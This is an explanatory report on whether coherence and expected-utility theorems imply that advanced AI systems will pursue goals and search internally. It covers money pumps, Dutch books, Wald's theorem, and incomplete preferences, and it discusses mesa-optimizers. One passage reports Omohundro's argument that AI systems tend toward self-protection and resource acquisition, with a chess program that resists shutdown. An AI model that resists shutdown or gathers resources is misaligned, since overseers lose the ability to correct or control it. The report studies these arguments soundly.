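# Coherence theorems and internal optimization: what expected-utility arguments show about agents and how they work inside

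## The question, its terms and a running example

Coherence arguments, which come from economics and decision theory, describe what an agent's choices must look like if the agent never works against itself. The usual conclusion is that such an agent behaves as though it had assigned a number to every possible outcome and always took the action with the highest average. Economists have used such results as a standard of rational choice since the 1940s. From about 2007, some people who worried about advanced AI also used them to predict what future machines would be like. On their view, these machines will pursue goals, and in some versions they will also contain a mechanism that searches for ways to reach those goals.

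The coherence theorems behind the prediction are about choices. They don't cover goals in the world or how a system works inside, so the prediction needs a good deal of other support.

### Preferences, lotteries and losses

In this literature, an *agent* is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Writers on coherence mostly determine an agent's preferences from its choices. Under the definition in *Coherence theorems*, an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple pizza if it takes the onion slice when it could have either. That page is on Arbital, a website where the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explained much of this material.

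Choices often have uncertain results. A *lottery* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. A *utility function* u gives each outcome a number, its utility. If a lottery yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its *expected utility* is the weighted average

EU = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

In a fruit example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an agent assigns utility 1 to an apple, 2 to an orange and 0.5 to a plum. Someone offers to take the agent's apple and toss a fair coin, then give the agent an orange on heads or three plums on tails. The offer has expected utility 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, and the apple has utility 1, so an expected-utility maximizer trades. Doubling every utility would not change any of its choices, because only the proportions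 matter here.

A strategy is *dominated* if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her strategy is dominated by not trading, which would have left her with three more apples and the same number of oranges. We can see this without knowing how much she likes either fruit, as long as she likes apples at all. No single exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange she got and then accepted two and three apples for the oranges she gave up.

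A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it could have kept. The standard case needs preferences that run in a circle, such as preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. An agent with these preferences and a slice of mushroom pizza pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge. It ends up with mushroom again and a penny less. No assignment of numbers to the toppings fits these preferences, because onion's number would have to be greater than itself. Coherence arguments generalize from such cases to the conclusion that an agent is open to a needless loss whenever no consistent set of numbers fits its choices. How far this holds depends on axioms about preference that the examples assume.

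Each trade in the pump looks fine on its own. The fault is in the agent's *policy*, the complete rule that determines what it does in each situation. An agent's choices are *coherent* if, taken together, they can be described as maximizing the expected value of a single utility function.

A *selection process* can produce a policy by keeping some systems and discarding others according to a measure of performance. Evolution and competition between firms are examples. Training a neural network is another, because it repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that improves a score.

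### From avoiding losses to searching for plans

The inference from coherence to internal search has four steps, which are easier to judge apart.

1. Capable systems avoid dominated strategies.
2. A system that avoids dominated strategies acts as if it maximizes expected utility.
3. A system that acts as if it maximizes expected utility pursues goals in the world.
4. A system that pursues goals in the world contains an internal search for actions that achieve them.

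Grace (2021) reconstructed most of this chain for the research group AI Impacts in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. In her version, danger follows directly from goals, because very competent agents tend to get what they want, which is bad for people whose goals differ from theirs.

The steps need different kinds of support. Whether capable systems avoid dominated strategies depends on how they come into being, and Grace names three ways pressure for coherence could act: the agent may reform its own preferences, the process that produces agents may favour coherent ones, or coherent agents may win in competition. The step to expected utility requires a proof. The step to goals depends on what the utility function ranges over, because a creature that lies twitching on the ground also maximizes a utility function, one that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and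 0 to anything else. The step to internal search is a claim about the system's internal machinery rather than its behaviour.

Steve Omohundro, whose company worked on self-improving AI, publicized an early form of the inference. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In a talk that September, Omohundro (2007) explained why he preferred to start from losses rather than from axioms, as von Neumann had. It is hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history must obey a given list of axioms, and much easier to argue that breaking them will make it waste time, space, matter or energy. He added that evolution removes only the weaknesses that actual situations expose, and gave the example of a bird that mistook its reflection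 in a car bumper for a rival and came back to attack it every day for a month. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses before they caused any loss.

His theorem, as he stated it, says that an agent with none of these weaknesses must act as a rational economic agent, which is a claim about behaviour. The word "architecture" also implies a claim about internal structure, for which Omohundro had a separate argument. In a November talk, Omohundro (2007) said that a sufficiently advanced AI will want to represent its preferences in an explicit utility function, because one takes little storage and rules out circular preferences. That argument applies to a system that redesigns itself, but not obviously to a network that training shaped from outside and that never edits its own workings.

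Yudkowsky's later pages claim less about how agents work inside. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that strong, general optimization removes any damaging incoherence simple enough for a human to predict. People should therefore expect an advanced agent to appear coherent to them, which is a weaker claim than saying it is coherent. The page also lists loopholes, such as incoherences too harmless to be worth the computation needed to remove them.

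The practical worry goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Omohundro argued that systems with harmless goals would still tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took care to prevent it. His stock example was a program built only to win at chess, which resists being shut down because it could then win no more games. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that a generic AI could develop such drives, but thought extra assumptions were needed to show that it very likely would, partly because an agent that is exploitable in theory may lose very little in practice.

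If every step of the inference holds, we can know something alarming about a capable system before seeing its design, and choosing a different design would not easily avoid the problem. If any step fails, the case for alarm has to rest on evidence about how particular systems came about and how they work inside.

### Acting as if, and searching inside

An *as-if maximizer* is a system whose behaviour fits the maximization of some utility function, however it works inside. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who cares only about how many lives he saves. If no rearrangement of the money would save more lives, Robert's spending fits some constant price per life, setting aside options too big for the budget. Suppose he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, with no options in between. Prices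 of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his choices. Robert need not have any price in mind. He may find the idea of pricing lives repugnant, and simply move money around until he can see no further improvement.

The claim that a system contains a search is about how the system works inside. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. This report uses *internal optimization*, or internal search, in much the same sense, to mean a process inside a system that generates or compares candidate actions or plans and picks among them by a criterion represented in the system.

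A bottle cap is not an optimizer in this sense. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm. A person did the optimizing earlier, by searching possible designs for one that worked. Hubinger and colleagues also don't count most organisms as optimizers, because organisms such as plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected, whereas human brains also plan. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *mesa-optimizer* for a system that optimizes internally and was itself produced by an outer optimizer, such as training.

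They also distinguish two senses in which a system might have an objective. A *behavioural objective* is one that can be inferred from what a system does, so even a bottle cap has the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A *mesa-objective* is the criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses in its search. Because training selects on performance, the mesa-objective may match the training objective in every situation that came up in training but differ from it elsewhere.

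None of this is an argument that goal pursuit requires search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but they concede in a footnote that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

### A game with ten turns

A small game makes the difference between behaviour and machinery concrete. It comes from Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, where it serves to illustrate consistency conditions on values. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn the player applies one of four operations:

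- If the number is divisible by 5, double it; otherwise do nothing.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- If the number is even, halve it; if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1.

An operation whose result would fall below 0 or above 99 does nothing. Every number has a score, and only the score of the number held after the tenth turn counts. The game involves no chance, so its only lotteries are sure things.

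Let the score equal the final number. A player who holds 23 can move to 70 with the last operation, add 2 to get 25, subtract 1 to get 22, or stay at 23. With two turns left, moving to 70 is a mistake, because the best final number from there is 72, whereas from 25 the player can reach 3 × 25 + 1 = 76. With all ten turns left, one optimal run from 23 goes through 25, 27, 29, 31, 94, 93, 95, 97 and 99, and then stays there.

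Here are three programs that can play perfectly.

| Program | What it stores | What it does on each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Move table | 1,000 moves, one for each number on each turn | Looks up the move for the current number and turn |
| Value table | The four operations and 1,100 values, including the 100 final scores | Compares the values of the numbers within one move and goes to the highest |
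| Tree search | The four operations and the 100 final scores | Follows every possible sequence of remaining moves to its end and makes the first move of the best one |

The *value* of a number at a given time is the best final score still reachable from it. Anyone can fill in the value table by working backwards. After the tenth turn the values are just the scores, and at each earlier time t

value(n, t) = the largest of value(f(n), t + 1) over the four operations f.

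The tree search needs more computation because it doesn't use stored values. It examines 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences on the first turn and 4⁹ = 262,144 on the second.

If the three programs break ties in the same way, for instance by taking the operation that comes first in the list, they make the same move in every position. They therefore share one policy, and each is an as-if maximizer of the final score. Only the tree search clearly performs internal optimization. The move table, like the bottle cap, compares nothing while it plays; any searching happened when someone filled it in. The value table is a marginal case. It compares candidate moves by a criterion it represents, but it looks only one move ahead and relies on earlier computation for everything beyond that.

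A selection process that used only final scores could not distinguish between these programs. If it also counted memory or computing time, it might favour one of them, and which one would depend on the task.

The programs behave differently when the scores change. Suppose that 0 becomes the best final number and 99 the worst, and that someone updates the list of 100 final scores in every program that has one. Starting from 23, the tree search now reaches 0 in eight moves. The move table has no scores to update, so it still climbs to 99. The value table also climbs for the first nine turns, because its stored values for those turns reflect the old scores. It uses the new scores only on its last move.

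## What the expected-utility theorems prove

Writers on AI have cited about half a dozen theorems to argue that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. Most of these are *representation theorems*, which show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, some utility function describes them, in some versions together with a set of probabilities. These theorems don't involve dominated strategies, so any connection to losses has to come from separate arguments, mainly money pumps, that an agent who breaks an axiom will incur losses.

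### Building utility numbers from choices

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known representation theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that compares lotteries. Write X ≿ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X, it is indifferent, written X ∼ Y. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z means a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Four axioms must hold for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

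- *Completeness.* X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both.
- *Transitivity.* If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- *Independence.* If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- *Continuity.* If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which X ≿ Y exactly when X has at least as much expected utility as Y. The theorem also assumes that only the overall probabilities matter, so a coin toss for a ticket to a second coin toss is the same as a one-in-four chance of the prize.

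The proof constructs utilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and onion to mushroom. We assign onion utility 1 and mushroom utility 0. To find pineapple's utility, we offer the agent a choice between a pineapple slice for sure and a lottery that gives onion with probability p and mushroom with probability 1 − p. By continuity, the agent prefers the lottery for some p below 1 and the pineapple slice for some p above 0. By independence, it always prefers a higher chance of onion, so its preference switches at a single value of p. It can't have a strict preference at that value, because by continuity a small enough change in p would not reverse one. By completeness, it is therefore indifferent there. If the switch comes at p = 0.7, pineapple has utility 0.7. *Measure of Morality* (2025) includes a full proof and shortens this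 step by taking the existence of such a probability as its continuity axiom.

The utility of 0.7 for pineapple now helps determine the agent's other choices. Suppose the agent must choose between an even chance of pineapple or mushroom and a lottery with a 30% chance of onion and a 70% chance of mushroom. The agent is indifferent between pineapple and a 70% chance of onion with mushroom otherwise, and independence (with the other axioms) lets us substitute that lottery for pineapple inside a larger one. The even chance of pineapple is therefore equivalent to a 35% chance of onion, and the agent must prefer it to the 30% chance. Every lottery over the three pizzas reduces in this way to some chance of the best one, and that chance is its expected utility. The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary, because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to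 them changes none of the agent's choices.

Utilities need not be proportional to quantities such as money or lives. Joe Carlsmith's essay series *On expected utility* discusses a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If utility is the number of lives saved, the gamble is worth 10 and the sure rescue 1. But an agent for whom saving 1,000 lives has only fifty times the utility of saving one will choose the sure rescue without breaking any axiom. Carlsmith concludes that the theory makes an agent's choices consistent but leaves the agent to decide how much each outcome is worth.

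People often break independence. In a 1953 example from the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1M) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5M), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both. The theorem doesn't settle whether these people are making a mistake.

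### Getting the probabilities from preferences too

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the probabilities are given, as with a roulette wheel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that they can be read as objective chances, whereas other theorists take probability to measure the agent's confidence.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The agent compares *acts*, each of which has some outcome in every possible state of the world. An agent that would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it snows treats rain as more probable than snow. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility function. One axiom is that the preference between betting on rain and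 betting on snow must not depend on the size of the prize. Another is that when two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect the choice between them. Savage also assumes that the world can be divided into events as improbable as one likes.

A case from Daniel Ellsberg shows how an agent can fail to have probabilities in this sense. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, while the second implies the reverse, since both of its bets include yellow.

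Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey's version drops Savage's strict division into acts, states and outcomes. The agent has preferences among propositions, including propositions about what it will do. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. This removes the need for artificial acts that pair any outcome with any state. A drawback is that different pairs of probability and utility functions can often fit the same preferences.

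If an agent breaks an axiom, these three theorems imply that no function of the required kind fits its preferences. They imply nothing about how well the agent will do, including whether it will suffer losses.

### Dutch books and degrees of belief

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and also 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the agent both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains. If the agent instead valued each ticket at 40 cents and would sell at that price, a buyer could get both for 80 cents and collect $1.

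The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probability assessments are consistent if and only if no one can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that loses in every case. If an agent's probabilities are consistent, each bet at the price they imply has an average gain of zero according to those probabilities. Any combination of such bets also averages zero, so it can't lose in every case. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses de Finetti's result as a possible test of AI models.

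A related result supports *conditionalization*, the rule that on learning E, an agent's new probability for A should be its old probability for "A and E" divided by its old probability for E. Suppose this ratio is 0.6 and E has probability 0.5, but the agent plans to move to 0.5 for A if it learns E. A bookmaker sells the agent, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true and refunds the price if E is false. If E is true, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 50 cents, so the agent loses 10 cents if E is true and nothing otherwise. The bookmaker also sells the agent a ticket that pays 10 cents if E is true, for 5 cents, which the agent considers a fair price. With both tickets, the agent loses 5 cents whether or not E is true.

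These results constrain degrees of belief, so an agent with circular preferences among pizzas can still have coherent probabilities for rain. The arguments do make some assumptions about preferences, namely that the agent accepts any bet it considers fair and values each additional dollar equally. *Revealed Rationality* treats beliefs and preferences separately. It uses other theorems to test whether a model's purchases are consistent with maximizing some utility function and whether its investments are consistent with maximizing expected utility.

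### Wald's theorem and the coin toss

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does involve dominated strategies. Suppose there are finitely many possible states of the world, observations and actions, and the agent may choose between policies at random. Every policy then has an expected payoff in each state. The theorem is that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected payoff for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

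Consider three policies and two states.

| Policy | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, since each does worse than C in one state. But tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B has an expected payoff of 5 in both states, so it dominates C. The theorem therefore implies that no probabilities make C the best policy. We can check this directly. If state 1 has probability p, the expected payoffs are 10p for A, 10(1 − p) for B and 4 for C, and at least one of A and B always has an expected payoff of 5 or more.

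If C's payoff were 6 in both states, no mixture of the others would dominate it, and C would be best for any p between 0.4 and 0.6. The payoffs reachable by mixing policies form a solid shape with flat sides. An undominated policy lies on the shape's outer edge, where a straight line touches it, and the slope of that line gives the ratio of the probabilities.

The argument assumes that the payoffs measure utility. A single toss yields 10 or 0, never the average of 5, so the coin toss beats C only for an agent that already judges gambles by their average payoff. Suppose the table is in dollars and the agent's utility is the square root of the dollars. Then A and B are each worth about 3.16 in their good state and C is worth 2 in both. The coin toss now averages 1.58, and C is the best policy when the states are equally probable. Arbital's statement of the theorem begins with a quantitative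 utility function on outcomes. Wald's theorem can therefore show that an agent with such a function must act as if it also had probabilities, but not that an agent must have such a function. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley made the corresponding point about the axioms, noting that the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

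### Money pumps against agents that look ahead

The representation theorems don't show that breaking the axioms leaves an agent worse off, but money pumps might. The most thorough attempt to show this is Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which covers all four axioms. Gustafsson requires that the agent know every offer in advance, because a rational agent can still lose to someone who knows more.

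This rules out the simplest money pumps. The agent with circular pizza preferences prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, each strongly enough to outweigh a penny. It starts with onion and will be offered three swaps in turn: onion for mushroom, mushroom for pineapple, and pineapple plus a penny for onion. If it judges each offer alone, it accepts all three and ends up with onion again, a penny poorer. If it instead reasons backwards from the last offer, it sees that it would accept that swap, so accepting the second would leave it with onion minus a penny. It prefers mushroom to that, so it would refuse the second. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending with mushroom, which it prefers to onion, so it accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

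*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) describes a different set of offers that exploits this agent. The agent again holds onion. It can first pay a penny to keep the onion and end the dealings. If it refuses, it can swap onion for pineapple and end the dealings. If it refuses again, it can swap onion for mushroom. It would accept that last offer, so the second offer is in effect a choice between pineapple and mushroom, and it would take pineapple. The first offer is therefore a choice between pineapple and onion minus a penny. The agent prefers the onion minus a penny, so it pays, although it could have kept both the onion and the penny by refusing every offer. A longer chain of such offers can make the agent pay more than $1 million, provided its preferences stay the same when every prize grows by the same small amount.

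Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight assumed that the agent would keep trusting its own future rationality even after it had acted irrationally. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the dealings at once, so they need only assume that the agent is rational, and expects to be, at points it can reach without a mistake.

All this applies to circles of strict preference. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, pointed out that the classic pump doesn't cover other failures of transitivity. An agent might be indifferent between onion and pineapple, and between pineapple and mushroom, but strictly prefer onion to mushroom. Gustafsson reaches such cases with three tickets, each of which yields a different pizza depending on which of three events happens:

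| Ticket | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom |
| 2 | Pineapple | Mushroom | Onion |
| 3 | Mushroom | Onion | Pineapple |

Swapping ticket 1 for ticket 2 improves the result in event 3, from mushroom to onion, and leaves the agent indifferent in the other events. Swapping ticket 2 for ticket 3, or ticket 3 for ticket 1, also improves the result in one event and leaves the agent indifferent in the others. If the agent prefers a ticket that is better in one event and equally good in the rest, its strict preferences among the tickets form a cycle, and the earlier pump works. But this argument depends on that extra principle about tickets, and Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity also assumes completeness.

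### The pump for independence

Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for sure to a coin toss for $3 million, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. It also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now it risks getting nothing either way. These preferences violate the independence axiom, because the second pair of options is the first pair with each option mixed with the same one-in-three chance of nothing.

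Suppose the agent owns a ticket that gives it the coin toss for $3 million if a certain event happens, and nothing otherwise. The event has probability 2/3, so the ticket is worth a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Someone offers to end all dealings for a penny and leave the agent with its ticket. If the agent refuses and the event happens, it will be offered a sure $1 million in exchange for the coin toss, which it knows it would accept. Refusing to pay therefore gives it a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which it likes less than its ticket minus a penny, so it pays. If it had turned down both offers, it would have kept the same ticket and been a penny richer whatever happened.

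Whether an agent loses money depends on how it plans as well as on what it prefers. Writers on these problems distinguish several kinds of chooser:

| Chooser | How it decides | Three pizza swaps | Penny up front for pizza | Penny up front for the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Judges each offer as if it were the only one | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
| Naive | Acts on a plan that looks good now, without asking whether it will stick to it | May pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |
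| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and reasons backwards | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays |
| Resolute | Adopts a plan and carries it out | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

The myopic agent never pays up front because it judges each offer on its own, and paying for something it already has is a bad deal. The resolute agent plans to refuse every offer, and does. It is the hardest case for the argument because it can violate independence without losing money to these schemes. It can stick to its plan when it holds the ticket, yet take the sure $1 million when offered only a choice between that and the coin toss.

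Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is irrational. When offered $1 million in place of the coin toss, the resolute agent prefers to swap but refuses. If it has changed its preferences in order to stick to the plan, then its original preferences were untenable. If it has made itself unable to accept, then it had the additional option of binding itself, which an exploiter could have made expensive. The agent might instead care intrinsically about not paying for what it could have kept, but by then the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. These replies rely on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach.

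These are good arguments about what rationality requires, but they are weaker grounds for predicting what machines will be like. Thornley stresses that Gustafsson's conclusions are about rational requirements, whereas coherence arguments are meant to show what advanced artificial agents will be like. A resolute machine, one that carries out its plans, keeps its money whether or not its last choice meets a philosopher's standard of rationality. Someone who predicts that machines will satisfy independence therefore has to explain why they wouldn't be built or trained to be resolute.

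Gustafsson's argument for independence also depends on his arguments for completeness and transitivity. He can rule out a reversal of preference, as in the ticket example, without assuming either. But the theorem's version of independence also forbids an agent that prefers X to Y from becoming indifferent once the same chance of Z is mixed into both, and he needs both assumptions to rule that out.

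For continuity, which draws on all the other axioms, he concedes that he has only something close to a money pump. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra bar. Such a person would pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk of death as to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. An exploiter can collect the sum and almost certainly give nothing in return, but the person's loss is never quite certain. Some preferences that satisfy every axiom except continuity never expose the agent to a sure loss.

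Even an agent with impeccable preferences can face a situation in which every strategy is dominated. For example, it might receive an endless series of offers, each adding a dollar to what it holds. If it accepts them all, it must return everything and pay a fee. Stopping after any number of offers is worse than stopping one offer later, and never stopping is worst. Gustafsson therefore counts only exploitation, meaning paying for something one could have kept for free, as a sign of irrationality, and not the mere loss of a sure gain.

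### Omohundro's derivation

Omohundro tried to do without the axioms in an appendix to his 2007 paper, well before Gustafsson's book. Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior*, summarized the steps approvingly. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, so an agent without this weakness has preferences that Smith calls "transitive (acyclic)". Now suppose the agent values a lottery at more than the average value of its prizes. A bookmaker can sell it the lottery, wait for the result and buy the prize back, on average for less. Over many repetitions the bookmaker's profit grows without limit. So the agent must value lotteries at their average, which means it maximizes expected utility.

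Thornley finds two errors here. Omohundro left out completeness, and so mistook the absence of circles for transitivity and wrongly assumed that transitive preferences always put everything in a single order. An agent might prefer onion pizza with a penny to onion alone, but have no preference between either of these and pineapple. These preferences contain no circle, but numbers can't represent them, because the two onion options need different numbers and pineapple would have to match both. Omohundro also left out continuity. He presented the step about lotteries as a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green, but Green had assumed every axiom except independence and claimed only to give independence qualified support.

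The bookmaker step has another problem, at least in Smith's version, where the values are prices in money. A homeowner who pays $1,200 for insurance that pays out $1,000 on average is trading with a bookmaker in this way, and the insurer profits over many policies. But an expected-utility maximizer also buys insurance if an extra dollar matters more to it when it is poor, so the step would rule out agents that satisfy all four axioms.

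### Is any of this a coherence theorem?

Thornley defines coherence theorems as theorems stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He reviewed the results that AI-safety writers had cited as coherence theorems and concluded that none fits this definition. The representation theorems don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments and Cox's theorem concern beliefs, with Cox's theorem deriving the laws of probability from conditions on reasonable degrees of belief. Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps connect preferences with losses, but they depend on contestable assumptions about how agents choose, and Thornley doesn't count their conclusions as theorems.

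Several readers objected to Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem. One commented that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is clearly a coherence theorem, since it shows that anyone with four intuitive properties can be represented as maximizing utility. The reader added that, by Thornley's reasoning, Arrow's impossibility theorem wouldn't really be about voting, because it too starts from assumptions about what good voting looks like. Thornley answered that he had explained his meaning in the first two sentences, and that his definition was as standard as any.

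Usage supports both sides to some extent. Arbital's page describes coherence theorems as showing that beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". It then adds another class, in which consistent beliefs or decisions merely correspond to some mathematical structure, and its list includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. But the argument about AI needs a theorem of the first kind, which identifies a penalty. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines a version of the argument, drawn from Omohundro and Yudkowsky, which concludes that advanced AI will behave as if maximizing expected utility. A theorem that assumes the four axioms can't establish this unless someone shows that advanced AI will satisfy them.

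Another commenter proved a small theorem that does start from the absence of money pumps. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any situation to any other, and no round trip makes it pay more than it receives. If it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C back to A. Otherwise the three moves would add up to a loss. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. The commenter noted that he had assumed completeness by giving the agent a price for every move.

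By then Thornley and the commenter agreed about nearly all of the mathematics. The commenter accepted that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, though he found the definition odd. Thornley accepted that Wald's theorem links undominated policies to expected utility once the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness is the premise that still needs support, and Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, the standard form of independence, and continuity also depend on it.

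## Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. An agent can fail this requirement and still choose whenever it has to, because it can pick arbitrarily between two options without preferring either or being indifferent between them.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley distinguishes indifference from incomplete preference by making one option slightly better. Suppose an agent has no preference between two pots, each containing ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to either pot, the agent will take that pot, so it was indifferent. Now suppose it has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, the agent might still have no preference. A lack of preference that persists when one option improves slightly is a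 *preferential gap*, and an agent with any such gap violates completeness.

An agent has two such gaps if it prefers onion pizza with a penny to onion pizza alone, but has no preference between pineapple pizza and either of these. We can use this example to test the arguments that follow.

### A loss that preferences permit but don't force

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the standard money pump for completeness in 1997. It consists of two offers that the agent knows about in advance.

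1. The agent holds onion and a penny. It can swap both for pineapple. It has no preference, so it may do either. If it refuses, the dealings end and it keeps what it has.
2. If it accepted, it now holds pineapple and can swap it for onion alone. Again it has no preference and may do either.

If an agent accepts both offers, it ends up with its onion slice but without its penny, although it could have kept both. If it refuses either offer, it loses nothing by its own standards, because it ends up with either the onion and the penny or the pineapple, which it doesn't consider worse.

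Circular preferences require the agent to make the trades that lead to a loss, while incomplete preferences only permit them. If the agent decided on each offer by tossing a fair coin, it would lose the penny one time in four. Looking ahead doesn't rule this out, because an agent that considers only what it can still get has no reason to refuse the second swap. It prefers onion with a penny to onion alone, but by then that option is no longer available.

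### Thornley's rule

Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option if it strictly prefers one it turned down earlier. In the example, an agent that traded onion plus a penny for pineapple will then refuse to trade the pineapple for onion alone.

Thornley proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, given three assumptions: the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a later choice among several options. The rule removes every option worse than A. If it removes an option X, it also removes any option Y that the agent likes less than X, because Y is worse than X and X is worse than A, so by transitivity Y is worse than A. The rule can't remove every option, because if they were all worse than A, the agent would have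 foreseen this and kept A.

The rule requires memory, because the agent must treat the choice between pineapple and onion differently depending on what it used to hold. This conflicts with Gustafsson's principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. But this agent is in a better position than the resolute agent that turned down a sure $1 million despite preferring it, because the rule only settles a choice that this agent's preferences left open.

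The rule also requires foresight. Suppose the agent trades its onion slice and penny for pineapple, but the seller unexpectedly takes the pineapple back and leaves the agent with only an onion slice, without the penny. The agent then has no choice that obeys the rule. Thornley attributes such losses to ignorance rather than to the agent's preferences, and an agent with complete preferences could suffer them too.

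### Incomplete preferences as a committee

In 2019, Wentworth gave a different account of agents with gaps. He read a gap as a tendency to keep whatever one has. Such an agent behaves like a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade. Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of outcomes. Two members are enough for the pizza example:

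| Outcome | Utility for member 1 | Utility for member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Onion and a penny | 2 | 1 |
| Onion | 1 | 0 |
| Pineapple | 0 | 2 |

Both members prefer onion with the penny to onion alone but disagree about everything else. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau proved a related result for choices under uncertainty. Dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms yields a set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

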